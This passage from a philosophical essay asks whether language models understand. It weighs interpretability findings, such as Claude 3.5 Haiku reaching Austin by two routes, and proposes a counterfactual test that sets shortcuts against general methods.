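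Whether the system understands addition depends on which account of understanding we use. It has a compact method that explains its success on new pairs, and having such a method seems to be part of grasping why an answer is correct. But it can't use addition to count apples or explain a mistake, so it lacks most of the abilities we would expect of a child who understood addition. An internal mechanism can show that a system didn't memorise its correct answers, but the mechanism alone doesn't provide everything that understanding involves.

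Beckmann and Queloz also emphasise that language models run several different mechanisms in parallel. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku reached Austin both through Texas and by a direct link from Dallas. The direct link doesn't show that the model failed to understand the question, since people also use shortcuts alongside fuller knowledge. An experienced doctor recognises measles at a glance and also knows how the virus causes the rash. Her shortcut is no evidence against her understanding, provided that she can set it aside when a patient's rash looks like measles but the history doesn't fit.

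The informative cases are those in which the shortcut and the general method give different answers. Suppose we tell a model that Texas has moved its capital to Houston, and then ask for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The memorised link from Dallas gives Austin, but first identifying the state as Texas should lead to Houston. If the model reliably answered Houston, and did as well with other invented changes, the general method would be determining its answers when the two conflicted. It would then be reasonable to say that the model understood this small subject, even though it sometimes used shortcuts.

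If the model answered Houston for some wordings and Austin for others, calling this "partial understanding" could mislead. A pupil who partly understands the seasons usually gets the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong, so a teacher can guess where to begin. If a model can instead explain a concept but fail at an easy use of it, it makes sense to speak of a different kind of understanding, because we can't use what we know about pupils to judge which of its answers to trust. We could say it has no understanding at all only if we held that understanding requires consciousness or that someone who understands never relies on a shortcut, and by the second standard the doctor wouldn't understand either.
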